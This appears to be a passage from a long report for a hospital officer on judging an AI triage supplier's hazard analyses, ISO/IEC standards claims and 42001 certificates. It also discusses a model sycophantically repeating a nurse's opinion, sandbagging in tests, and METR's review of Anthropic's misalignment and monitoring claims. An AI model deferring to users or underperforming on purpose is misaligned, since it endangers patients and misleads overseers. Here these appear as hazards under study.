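If the assistant instead places patients in the queue by itself, with nobody reviewing its decisions, it clearly has the kind of authority that category 1 describes, even though the definition refers to control over hardware and a queue is not hardware. The index becomes 1, and the supplier has to add an analysis of the code.

The list of hazards can stay the same when the assistant moves from index 2 to index 1. A heart attack without chest pain, another patient's record and text left over from the previous patient are on the list in both cases, with the same severity. Some entries should change, since an assistant working alone has no nurse to defer to and none to notice that a patient has turned grey. But the move doesn't by itself oblige the supplier to look for such changes. The rigor tasks can turn up new hazards, which the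 supplier must then record, but they start from functions that somebody has already marked as important to safety. The hospital would also learn little about the model from the extra analysis, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of learned numbers and not on code that a reviewer can read.

The category can depend on a hazard that nobody has found. Category 3 assumes independent safeguards, but a nurse is no longer independent of the assistant if its rating just repeats the opinion she typed in. If the other safeguards are weak, the advisory version belongs in category 2 and needs the same level of rigor as the autonomous version. The supplier would correct the category only if it already knew that the model's ratings follow nurses' opinions.

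### What completed rigor tasks are evidence of

The Department defines the level of rigor in terms of confidence that a software function "will perform as required". That confidence doesn't cover anything the requirements leave out, such as the model's deference to the nurse.

A record of completed rigor tasks is therefore process evidence. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a similar approach in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, and states the key assumption that an adequate level of rigor can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The results of the in-depth safety tests are direct evidence, so the hospital should ask for them and for the cases the testers chose.

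A programme can follow the standard without completing the rigor tasks. If the tasks for index 1 are missing or unfinished, the contractor records the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or to prepare a formal request to accept the High risk. The officer should therefore ask whether the supplier did the tasks or somebody accepted the risk of not doing them.

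The content of the work can vary too. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives contractors detailed guidance on software safety tasks. But *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the military standard "provides little definition" of mitigation strategies for different levels of risk, and uses the car industry's standard to supplement it.

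### Defence guidance on machine learning

Green, a Navy engineer speaking in a personal capacity, points out that MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on AI or machine learning. The Air Force had already called the guidance "woefully lacking" in the cover letter to its 2021 draft, which Green quotes. It also noted that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft included an unfinished criticality matrix for AI.

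Some proposed additions extend the level of rigor. In 2022 Nagy, another Navy engineer, was leading a joint effort to set a level of rigor for AI-enabled systems. Green describes fourteen tasks that came out of Nagy's work, across five stages from requirements to testing, each with questions for the developers to answer. Other proposals change the hazard search. Green suggests that the team doing the preliminary hazard analysis should look at the data early, and that programmes may need a separate hazard assessment for data. For the triage assistant, the team could check whether the data include enough cases of heart attack without chest pain. Checking the data in this way seems more useful for coverage than further checks on code.

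*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, warns that existing hazard analyses "may be ill suited" to the flexibility and uncertainty of some AI systems. Mutuel recommends supplementing them with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts map who or what controls each process, then ask when it would be unsafe to give a control action, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it too long or stop it too soon. An action can be unsafe even if nothing has failed, so a team could list as an unsafe action a rating that merely repeats the nurse's opinion, which it could not easily do with a method that looks for malfunctions. The team would still have to think of the case, and Mutuel calls such methods an avenue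 but "not a complete solution". The same office had also begun revising its regulation to adapt the control categories and levels of rigor to AI.

The Pentagon's AI office has since taken a broader approach in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that developers state explicit claims about a system and support them with evidence, which can include hazard analyses done under MIL-STD-882E. It warns that many traditional safety processes "can prove insufficient" for AI, and it broadens the standard's definition of a hazard to cover harm to society and to the mission. But it lets developers choose their own risk assessment methods, so a supplier could follow the framework and still do a poor job of looking for hazards. Its most promising idea for coverage, left to future work, is a database of hazards common to AI systems.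 Suppliers could use it to look up problems they had never seen, such as a model deferring to a confident user.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

An authority named in the Department's acquisition instructions must formally accept the risks before a programme exposes anyone to "known system-related hazards". For risks rated Serious or High, a user representative at an equivalent level must agree first.

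Suppose the supplier estimates that the assistant will miss a heart attack, and the patient will die, once in 100,000 patients. A hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year would expect about one such death a year. On the Department's example scale, one in 100,000 is "Remote", which covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand. A Remote chance of a Catastrophic accident is a Serious risk, so the users' representative has to agree to it.

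The hazard of the nurse's note has no such entry, and nobody has estimated its probability or formally accepted its risk, although patients would be exposed to it from the first day. The Department expects some hazards to be discovered only during use, through accident reports and user feedback, and it requires a new risk acceptance decision when they are.

A civilian hospital has no authority of this kind unless it appoints one. If the supplier's register lists a risk as "accepted", the officer should ask who accepted it, because neither the supplier nor an army clinic can accept it on behalf of this hospital's patients. The medical director could be that authority, with the head of triage nursing representing the users. Before signing, both should see what the clinic's contract excluded, starting with the model.

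## Judging a claim to follow IEC 31010 or ISO/IEC 23894

The supplier's third document is a signed, one-sentence statement: "We manage the risks of the triage assistant in accordance with ISO/IEC 23894, using techniques from IEC 31010." Both standards build on ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, and the statement makes little sense without it.

### The ISO 31000 process

ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), the text of ISO 31000, is a 16-page guide that any organisation can apply to any type of risk. These are the main steps of its process, with what the supplier might do at each:

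1. Context: decide what the assessment covers and how to judge the risks. The supplier limits it to adult patients at a staffed desk and decides how often the assistant may miss a heart attack.
2. Identification: find and describe the risks. The team writes down that the assistant may under-rate a heart attack without chest pain.
3. Analysis: work out how likely each risk is and what would follow. In tests, the assistant misses one such heart attack in 50.
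4. Evaluation: compare the result with the criteria from step 1. One in 50 is too many.
5. Treatment: do something about it. The supplier adds a question about nausea and tiredness.
6. Monitoring: check that the change worked and watch for new risks. The hospital reports every heart attack that the assistant rated as non-urgent.

The organisation also consults the people affected, keeps records, and repeats the steps as it learns more. Most of the hazards on the supplier's list will come from step 2, but a decision in step 1 can shorten the list. For example, once the supplier limits the assessment to adults, nobody has to look for hazards to children.

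ISO confirmed ISO 31000:2018 in 2023 and is now revising it. The comment period for a draft of the third edition closed in March 2026. A new edition will not automatically change ISO/IEC 23894, because ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition by date.

### Choosing from 42 techniques

IEC 31010 summarises techniques for use within this process. The 2019 edition has 42, grouped by purpose, with only five in the group for identifying risk. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each of these would have led the supplier's team to the hazard of the nurse's note, which the team's HAZOP missed.

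| Technique | What the team does | Would it reach the nurse's note? |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists and taxonomies | Goes through a list of known risks | Yes, if the list includes models that defer to users |
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | Divides the system into elements and asks how each could fail | Probably not, since nothing fails when the model defers |
| HAZOP | Applies guide words to the design intent | Only if the team states the intent well |
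| Scenario analysis | Describes ways the future could turn out | Perhaps, if someone describes a busy night and a confident nurse |
| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | Asks "what if" questions, prompted by words such as "timing" | Perhaps; "What if the nurse has already decided?" is a natural question |

The other 37 techniques are mainly for purposes such as collecting opinions, calculating financial losses, comparing options and presenting results. A supplier that held one brainstorming session and put the results in a coloured risk matrix has used two techniques from IEC 31010. A supplier that did only a cost/benefit analysis has used one, without looking for hazards.

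Some techniques outside the group of five can also help find hazards. In a fishbone analysis, the team starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. If the outcome were a patient with a heart attack being sent back to the waiting room, the team would have to ask what could make the model's rating too low, and the nurse's opinion is a plausible answer. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett found the method useful for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but unsuited to risks that involve non-linear interactions. IEC 31010's catalogue has no entry for STPA, the method that Mutuel recommended for AI systems. A supplier that used STPA would have gone outside the standard but might have searched for hazards more effectively.

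The choice of technique should depend on how new and complex the situation is. IEC considers its techniques most applicable where complexity is moderate and some information is available. For very novel or complex issues, it warns that conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful" and suggests using several to gain a partial understanding. The assistant's queue software is an ordinary program of moderate complexity. The general-purpose model is much closer to the very novel cases, so a supplier that used only one technique for it would need to justify that choice.

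### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds for AI

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) follows the clause order of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. It adopts eight principles from ISO 31000 but adds nothing to three of them. One of those three, that risk management should be structured and comprehensive, is the principle most closely related to coverage. The benefit ISO gives for a comprehensive approach is "consistent and comparable results", but two teams can produce consistent lists that leave out the same hazard.

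The advice on the other principles is more useful. ISO/IEC recommend that developers consult a wide range of people inside and outside the organisation, keep track of how others use their systems, and look for previously unknown risks as part of continual improvement. Contracts or intellectual property rights can prevent a developer from seeing how customers use a system, and ISO/IEC advise recording these restrictions. The hospital should therefore ask whether the supplier can see what nurses type into the notes box. If the supplier can't, it is unlikely to learn about the hazard from how nurses use the system.

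Ziosi and colleagues add that AI standards recommend identifying possible events through incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and expert interviews. A usability study at a real triage desk might well have revealed the nurse's habit. Incident databases are a weaker source because many depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent events that attract publicity.

Annex B lists common AI risk sources, which are elements that could create risk alone or in combination. Ziosi and colleagues mention the complexity of the environment, lack of transparency, problems with hardware or the system's life cycle, and whether the technology is ready for its intended use. A team can use these as headings for its search. Under "lack of transparency", it might notice that the nurse cannot see why the model chose a rating, but somebody would still have to realise that the model was repeating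 the nurse's own opinion. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A 2024 profile for generative AI from NIST, the United States standards agency, treats interaction between people and AI as a critical source of risk, which would have led the team more directly to examine the nurse's role.

### Why nobody can fail the guidance

ISO states that ISO 31000 "cannot be used for certification purposes", and ISO/IEC 23894 lets each organisation customise the guidance. If the officer finds that the supplier never consulted a patient, the supplier can reply that it adapted the process to its circumstances. ISO also notes that parts of the process might already exist in an organisation, so a company with a monthly risk meeting could call the meeting a partial implementation. A supplier may instead cite EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, which is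 the same guidance adopted as a European standard.

IEC stated in the 2009 edition of IEC 31010 that the standard was not intended for "certification, regulatory or contractual use" and did not deal specifically with safety. The scope of the 2019 edition has no such warning, and IEC now says the techniques can be used to demonstrate that an organisation has met regulatory requirements. The 2019 edition is still guidance, so a supplier cannot breach it.

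This flexibility is reasonable, because a fixed list of required techniques would suit a pump better than a model that gains new abilities with each update. But when the standard leaves the choice open, a supplier's claim to follow it is informative only if the supplier reports which techniques it used, why it chose them, and what they found. The officer can check each of these details and could find it false.

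Much of the evidence a supplier offers will concern its process. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches legal duties to ways of checking them. For risk identification, it cites both IEC 31010 and ISO/IEC 23894 and classifies the check as a control on the process, not a test of the system. Only one of the paper's nine risk management checks is a test, and it concerns monitoring for anomalies and new hazards after release.

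### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the definition in ISO/IEC 42001 is similar. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014), known as Guide 51, uses the safety engineers' definition, which is based on the probability and severity of harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In a note to ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC warn that the difference between such definitions "can often cause confusion".

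This difference can leave a hazard off the list. Suppose the supplier has three objectives for the assistant: to cut the median waiting time by 20 per cent, to agree with the nurse's rating for at least 95 per cent of patients, and to leak no medical records. Some patients have difficulty reading and writing, so they type short, vague accounts, and the assistant tends to rate these patients too low. If 2,000 of the hospital's 100,000 emergency patients a year are in this group, and the assistant under-rates 10 per cent of them, it under-rates 200 people a year.

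If the nurses disagreed with all 200 ratings, the agreement rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The median waiting time would hardly change, and no records would leak. A HAZOP team might raise the hazard under the guide word "less", but a manager who kept only risks to the three objectives could reasonably remove it. If one in 100 of the under-rated patients came to serious harm while waiting, that would be two people a year. Guide 51 defines this as a risk, so the team would have to list it and judge whether it is tolerable.

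Following Guide 51 would also have improved the search. The guide advises starting with the likely users, including people made vulnerable by age, disability or level of literacy, then considering the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is any use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can lead to. The nurse's note would count, as it would under IEC's similar advice to HAZOP designers.

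Nothing in ISO 31000 prevents a supplier from making patient safety an objective. If it adds "no patient comes to avoidable harm because of a rating", the hazard belongs on the list under either definition. ISO/IEC also recommend considering the effects of AI on safety, fairness and human rights. But the list still depends on which objectives the supplier wrote down, a weakness the European Commission has also seen in organisation-centred standards. Fear of lawsuits won't make up for a missing objective if nobody traces the harm back to the assistant, which could easily happen when a patient typed three words and got worse in the waiting room.

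The officer should therefore ask for the objectives along with the register, and do the same with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A supplier that adopts the safety definition can still miss hazards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 explains that "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards", so the word offers no assurance about hazards nobody has recognised.

### How frontier developers look for hazards

The supplier did not build the underlying model, so the hospital also depends on the model developer's search for hazards. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that these frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic method of identifying hazards.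 Mylius is arguing for one such method, STPA, and a developer may do more than it publishes, but the hospital can rely only on what the developer is willing to show.

A developer can claim to use IEC 31010 after an unstructured search of this kind, because the standard's catalogue includes brainstorming, interviews and the Delphi technique, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds. A developer that had only held workshops could truthfully sign the supplier's sentence.

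Ziosi and colleagues identify a gap in subject matter as well as method. Many developers' frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and its tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly in tests. The frameworks cover where and how people will use the model less systematically. The hazard of the nurse's note depends on those conditions, including the notes box and how much the nurse trusts the rating. Ziosi and colleagues class this gap as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree on a practice but organisations have not put it into effect. They treat the difficulty of finding unknown risks and complex interactions as a deeper problem, because it challenges the established methods themselves.

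Both papers discuss frameworks from 2025 or earlier, so the officer should get the developer's current framework and look for a named method, the range of uses that method covered, and any mention of hospitals. If healthcare is missing, the supplier has to search for the hazards of using the model at a triage desk rather than cite the developer's work.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The supplier's one-sentence statement is the weak version of the claim. To get a stronger one, the officer can ask:

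- Which techniques did you use on the assistant, and why did you choose them over the others?
- What did each technique find that the earlier ones had not?
- What were your objectives, and did you count harm to patients that would not affect them?
- What did you exclude, and does that include the underlying model?
- Which patients, nurses and doctors did you consult?
- What did you write down under each risk source in Annex B?
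- What can you see of how nurses use the assistant, and what have you added to the register since release?

A strong version might read:

> In March 2026 we assessed version 3 of the assistant, including the underlying model, for adult patients at a staffed desk. We counted anything that could injure a patient as a hazard, whatever its effect on our business. We used SWIFT because triage nurses could take part with little training. We added a fishbone analysis because the model has no complete specification to compare its behaviour with. Three nurses, an emergency doctor, two former patients and an engineer from the model's developer took part. We identified 31 hazards with SWIFT and 12 with the fishbone analysis, and 7 of those 12 were new. We did not consider children or network failures. The register and both sets of notes are attached.

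The officer can test nearly every sentence in this version, for example by telephoning the nurses, checking the version number and counting the entries. The hospital can also see from the exclusions where it has to search for hazards itself, starting with network failures.

The seven new hazards show that the supplier was right to use a second technique, but also that SWIFT had missed at least 7 of the 38 hazards now on the register. A third technique might well find more. The supplier has given the hospital a specific reason to doubt that the register is complete, which is more useful than the signed sentence it sent at first.

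## Reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The supplier's fourth document is a one-page certificate with a certifier's logo and two dates three years apart. Its scope is an "AI management system for the development and support of patient-flow software, in accordance with statement of applicability version 2." Unlike the signed sentence about ISO/IEC 23894, the certificate is based on requirements that an auditor could have found unmet. To judge its value, the officer has to know which requirements concern hazards and how an auditor checks them.

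### What the supplier had to do about hazards

The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. Most concern how an organisation is run, such as its leadership, training, records and internal audits. The table lists the ones that relate to finding hazards.

| Clauses | What the organisation must do | What the supplier might show for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 Risk criteria | Set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones | A limit on how often the assistant may under-rate a heart attack |
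| 6.1.2 and 8.2 AI risk assessment | Define a process for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks; repeat it at planned intervals and when something significant changes | A dated register, with a new assessment after each change of model |
| 6.1.3 and 8.3 AI risk treatment | Choose controls, compare them with Annex A, and write a statement of applicability | A list of controls, with a reason for each inclusion and exclusion |
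| 6.1.4 and 8.4 AI system impact assessment | Assess how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies | A document on what a wrong rating does to different kinds of patient |

The supplier sets the risk criteria itself. Suppose the assistant misses one in 50 heart attacks without chest pain. A supplier that allows one in 100 has to improve the assistant, while a supplier that allows one in 20 can leave it unchanged. Both conform to the standard. The auditor checks that the criteria exist and that staff applied them.

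The risk assessment shares a weakness with ISO 31000: a hazard that affects none of the organisation's own AI objectives can be left out. The impact assessment partly corrects this because it starts with the people the system affects, and the supplier must consider its results in the risk assessment. The impact assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse, which is the supplier's team's best chance of thinking of a nurse who types an opinion into the notes box. But the clause doesn't list any misuses, and a team that considered only shared passwords and unlocked screens would probably meet it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives detailed guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment and what to record, but a supplier can get the certificate without using it.

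Four annexes follow the clauses. Annex A, a list of 38 controls, is labelled "normative", which normally means binding, but a supplier doesn't have to adopt all 38. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to compare its own controls with the list and justify what it leaves out. Annex B is also normative, but it gives advice on putting the controls in place, which a supplier can depart from without giving a reason. Annexes C and D are for information only. Annex C has the list of risk sources, such as the level of automation and the complexity of the environment. A supplier can therefore become certified without consulting the part of the standard most likely to remind it of a hazard. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Ben-Gurion University, derives 159 audit questions from Clauses 4 to 10 and treats the annexes as adding no requirements of their own.

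The officer should ask for version 2 of the statement of applicability, which is the version the certificate refers to, and look first at the entries for two Annex A controls. One concerns suppliers, and if the company excluded it, perhaps nobody has managed the relationship with the developer of the general-purpose model. The other concerns event logs, without which the company can hardly see how nurses use the assistant.

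### From scope statement to surveillance visit

The general rules for certifying management systems of any kind are in ISO/IEC 17021-1. For the supplier, the process would run like this:

1. Scope. The supplier proposes which products, sites and activities to include, and the certifier confirms the wording.
2. Stage 1 audit. Auditors read the main documents, including the results of the supplier's internal audits, and judge whether the supplier is ready.
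3. Stage 2 audit. Auditors interview staff and examine records to see whether the supplier does what its documents describe.
4. Nonconformities. Auditors write down each requirement that the supplier has not met. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The supplier must correct any of these before it gets the certificate, and must have an acceptable plan for the minor ones.
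5. Decision. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. Surveillance. Auditors return at least once a year and look at part of the system.
7. Recertification. After three years the supplier goes through a fuller audit again.

The software company Salesforce describes the same cycle on the page for its own certificate, *ISO 42001:2023*.

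Auditors look at samples. Suppose the supplier's scope includes five AI products and the auditors pick two at random to examine closely. The chance that they open the triage assistant's file is 2 in 5, or 40 per cent. If they pick again at random at each of two surveillance visits after the initial audit, the chance that they open it at least once rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. A sensible auditor would do better by deliberately choosing the riskiest product. After opening the file, the auditor still has to notice any problem with it.

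An auditor judges the supplier against the standard's clauses. If the supplier switched to a new model in March without doing a new risk assessment, that is a nonconformity, because Clause 8.2 requires one when a significant change occurs. The auditor can prove it by comparing the date of the switch with the date of the last assessment. If the supplier did the assessment on time but left out the nurse's note, the omission is harder to cite, because no clause mentions such notes or models that defer to users. An auditor who knew about sycophancy might raise the point in conversation, but would struggle to name a requirement that the supplier had failed.

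### What certifiers must do and what they do not test

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, covering their knowledge of AI, the time they allow for an audit, and their impartiality. Impartiality needs rules because the company under audit pays the auditor, and because a certifier that helped a supplier write its impact assessment and then approved it would be reviewing its own work. NABCB, India's accreditation board, quotes some of the rules in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier's staff may lecture at public training courses if they give only generic, publicly available information, but this exemption does not cover courses for a particular client. They may visit a client before the audit only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

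These rules make a careless or friendly audit less likely, but the audit still doesn't test the product. An auditor does not test the assistant on several hundred descriptions of heart attacks, draw up a second list of hazards to compare with the supplier's register, or observe a busy triage desk. The auditor may read the supplier's test reports, mainly to check that the supplier ran the tests it had planned. Surve and colleagues write that conformity assessment "does not validate the technical security or safety properties" of the system.

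Marketing can blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a product. The software vendor Anaplan writes that certification means an independently audited system "that actually proves those commitments" to transparency and accountability. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from using the certifier's mark in any way that suggests a product has passed, so displaying it on the assistant's login screen would be a breach.

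### Anthropic's certificate

The supplier may also forward a certificate belonging to the developer of the underlying model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It named the certifier as Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The audit came before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so Schellman cannot have worked to the published version of those rules.

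The certificate appears to be current. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001:2023 among its credentials in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) was created or renewed on 21 October 2025. On the usual three-year cycle, a certificate issued around the time of the announcement would run until about January 2028. Customers can look up the certificate by company name or certificate number in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*.

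Scope is harder to establish. The announcement, the help article and the registry entry contain no scope statement, so the officer has to get it from the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center. The help article covers business products and points readers to another article for consumer plans, but the officer should not infer the scope from this, because a list of credentials on a support page does not define what Schellman audited. Salesforce's scope is easier to find because the heading of its certificate page names the products (its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI). According to Anaplan, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also hold certificates, and the officer would need the scope statement from either company before relying on its certificate.

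Even without the exact wording of the scope, it is clear that the certificate covers Anthropic's AI management system. Anthropic describes the system's key elements as policies for design and deployment, testing and monitoring, information for users, and defined roles and oversight. It calls the certificate independent validation of a "comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". The validation applies to that framework. It does not cover whether any particular Claude model has a particular dangerous tendency, the supplier's software, or the hospital's triage desk, which Anthropic's staff have presumably never seen.

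### METR's review of a risk report

METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, has examined a question much closer to coverage at the same company. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the risks of its own models, which is 186 pages long according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case there on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is low. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", amounts to a claim of coverage. The argument for it is about two pages long.

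In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of limits on what the models could do, and much less because of safeguards or training that had given the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

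Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

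METR did not assess the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and neither review is evidence that Schellman got anything wrong. An auditor could correctly find that Anthropic has a process for assessing risk, with people in charge of it and records to prove it. METR could also be right that the argument from Anthropic's risk work is too weak to rule out misalignment. A hospital could learn from the certificate whether Anthropic trains its staff and audits itself, but it would have to read the review to learn about METR's doubts.

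The certifier also has the easier job, because each clause calls for something fairly definite, such as a document, a date or a person who can explain the procedure. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nothing comparable exists for the danger of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about it that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. On that view, auditors can certify management systems today partly because people already know how to check them.

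### How much a conforming answer can hide

Surve and colleagues designed CEDAR-42001 to make an audit produce more than a pass or a fail. An assessor records the evidence for each of the 159 questions, and fixed rules turn the answer into a finding: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or "not assessed". In a second stage, the assessor scores the same practice from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, including how well the organisation monitors and improves it. The assessor also notes which part of the system the practice concerns, from the sensors up to human supervision.

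The researchers tried it on Meridian Robotics, an invented company with a fleet of mobile robots. Of the 159 answers, 143 conformed, or about 90 per cent. Only 49 of those 143 reached what the researchers call high assurance, meaning an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. When they varied the cut-off and the way of averaging, the high-assurance share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent.

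These percentages should not be applied to real companies. Surve and colleagues wrote Meridian's records themselves and gave it good emergency stops and poor oversight of its AI, so some gap was bound to appear. A low score also meant that the records contained little evidence of monitoring or improvement, not necessarily that a control had failed. And Meridian had seven major nonconformities, so a certifier following the rules would not have certified it until it had corrected them.

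The kinds of weakness are more informative than the percentages. Meridian did not monitor its models' performance in service. It had only partly checked a perception model bought from a supplier, and it had left the fleet's communication network out of the scope of its management system, although that network carried the stop messages. The triage supplier could likewise only partly check the model it bought and leave the link to the hospital's records out of scope. Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned the management of the organisation as a whole, and only 32 covered everything from the sensors to the people supervising the robots.

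### The Cruise robotaxi, looked at afterwards

Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian, and the remote assistants could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators later also found faults in how the company had communicated about the accident.

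The researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. The method also distinguished between faults that an audit would have graded the same. The company's incomplete communication and the taxi's decision to move were both major nonconformities, but the first requires changes in management and the second requires changes in the control software.

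A result as bad as 50 out of 51 was almost inevitable, because accident investigators write about what failed and seldom about the routines that worked, and the record contained no answers to the other 108 questions. The researchers used the same documents to score the company and to interpret the scores, so they do not present the exercise as a validation. A single analyst derived the questions, and nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would score the evidence alike.

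Hindsight is the main limit on judging coverage. Cruise had no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since the standard was published in December 2023, two months after the accident. Now that everyone knows a person can be trapped under a stationary taxi, it is easy to place that hazard under Clause 8.1, which covers the control of operations. An auditor applying the same clause in September 2023, before the accident, would have asked to see how Cruise planned and controlled its operations. Cruise could have documented this at length without anyone having thought of a pedestrian trapped under a taxi.

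### The case for certification

The certificate is still useful, and a hospital choosing between two otherwise similar suppliers would be right to prefer the one that has it. Many hazards go unaddressed for ordinary reasons, such as someone noticing a problem but having nobody to tell, the person responsible leaving, or the team forgetting to look again after an update. A management system is a reasonably good remedy for such failures. A certified supplier has to assign responsibility for its AI risks to particular people, so the officer can find out who they are and call them. It also has to repeat the assessment when the model changes, which is when an old HAZOP report stops being reliable.

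The annual audit helps enforce these duties. Staff are more likely to have done the risk assessment if they know an outside auditor will ask for it, and the auditor may notice things they have stopped seeing. Vanta, which sells compliance software, reports that its own audit led it to create a new AI impact assessment with separate questions for each product feature. Vanta has an obvious interest in praising audits, but the change is specific and of the right kind. A supplier that assessed the triage assistant feature by feature would eventually reach the notes box and have to record who types in it.

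Repeated review does not guarantee a quick correction. According to the August 2026 blog post, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Anthropic probably held its certificate for much of that time. It would be unfair to blame the auditors, who may have had no reason to sample that classifier, but the case suggests that a fault can last for months even in a company with many reviews.

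Surve and colleagues recommend a study that would help show whether certified companies find more of their hazards than other companies do. Several assessors would audit working management systems, and researchers would compare the results with independent technical findings. Until someone does that study, the officer can learn more by asking for the documents behind the certificate: the scope statement, the impact assessment for the assistant, and the list of nonconformities with what the supplier did about each. Annex A also includes a control for letting outsiders report harmful effects. If the supplier has adopted it, the officer can report the nurse's note that way, and the auditor can ask at the next surveillance visit what happened to the report.

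## Comparing what hazard studies found with what they missed

All four of the supplier's documents depend on the premise that searches using recognised methods usually find most of the important hazards. Researchers have tested this since about 1980, mostly in chemical plants and mostly with HAZOP. Accident inquiries provide further evidence, because investigators often check whether the hazard that killed people was on the list engineers had drawn up beforehand.

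### The problem of the yardstick

Measuring coverage requires a complete list of a system's hazards, which nobody has. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes several ways around this problem. A researcher can compare the analysis with an exhaustive one, but only for a narrow set of hazards, such as the wrong actions an operator could take at a control panel. Otherwise, the researcher can compare it with accident reports from similar plants or with what later goes wrong in the plant itself.

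Taylor and colleagues tried all of these on a new methanol distillation unit. The HAZOP meetings took three people two six-hour days, and two people then spent another two days analysing operator errors. Even so, the company added some safety equipment only after ad hoc checks during commissioning exposed a need that the analysis had missed. The report came out just after commissioning, and Taylor and colleagues thought that only several years of operation could show whether the analysis had succeeded. A companion report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981), argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated, which would be useful to know about any register.

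Taylor and colleagues also define completeness in two ways, as the share of risk sources found and as the share of expected loss that those sources account for. The two results can differ widely. If the triage supplier has found 40 of 50 important hazards, it scores 80 per cent on the first definition, but only 50 per cent on the second if the ten it missed would cause half of all the injuries. Most published figures are counts of hazards or causes that aren't weighted by harm.

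### The Finnish evaluations

*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) evaluated HAZOP and a method for analysing manual work by comparing their findings with those of a second team working independently on the same object, those of other methods of analysis, and reports of actual accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives the main results for HAZOP.

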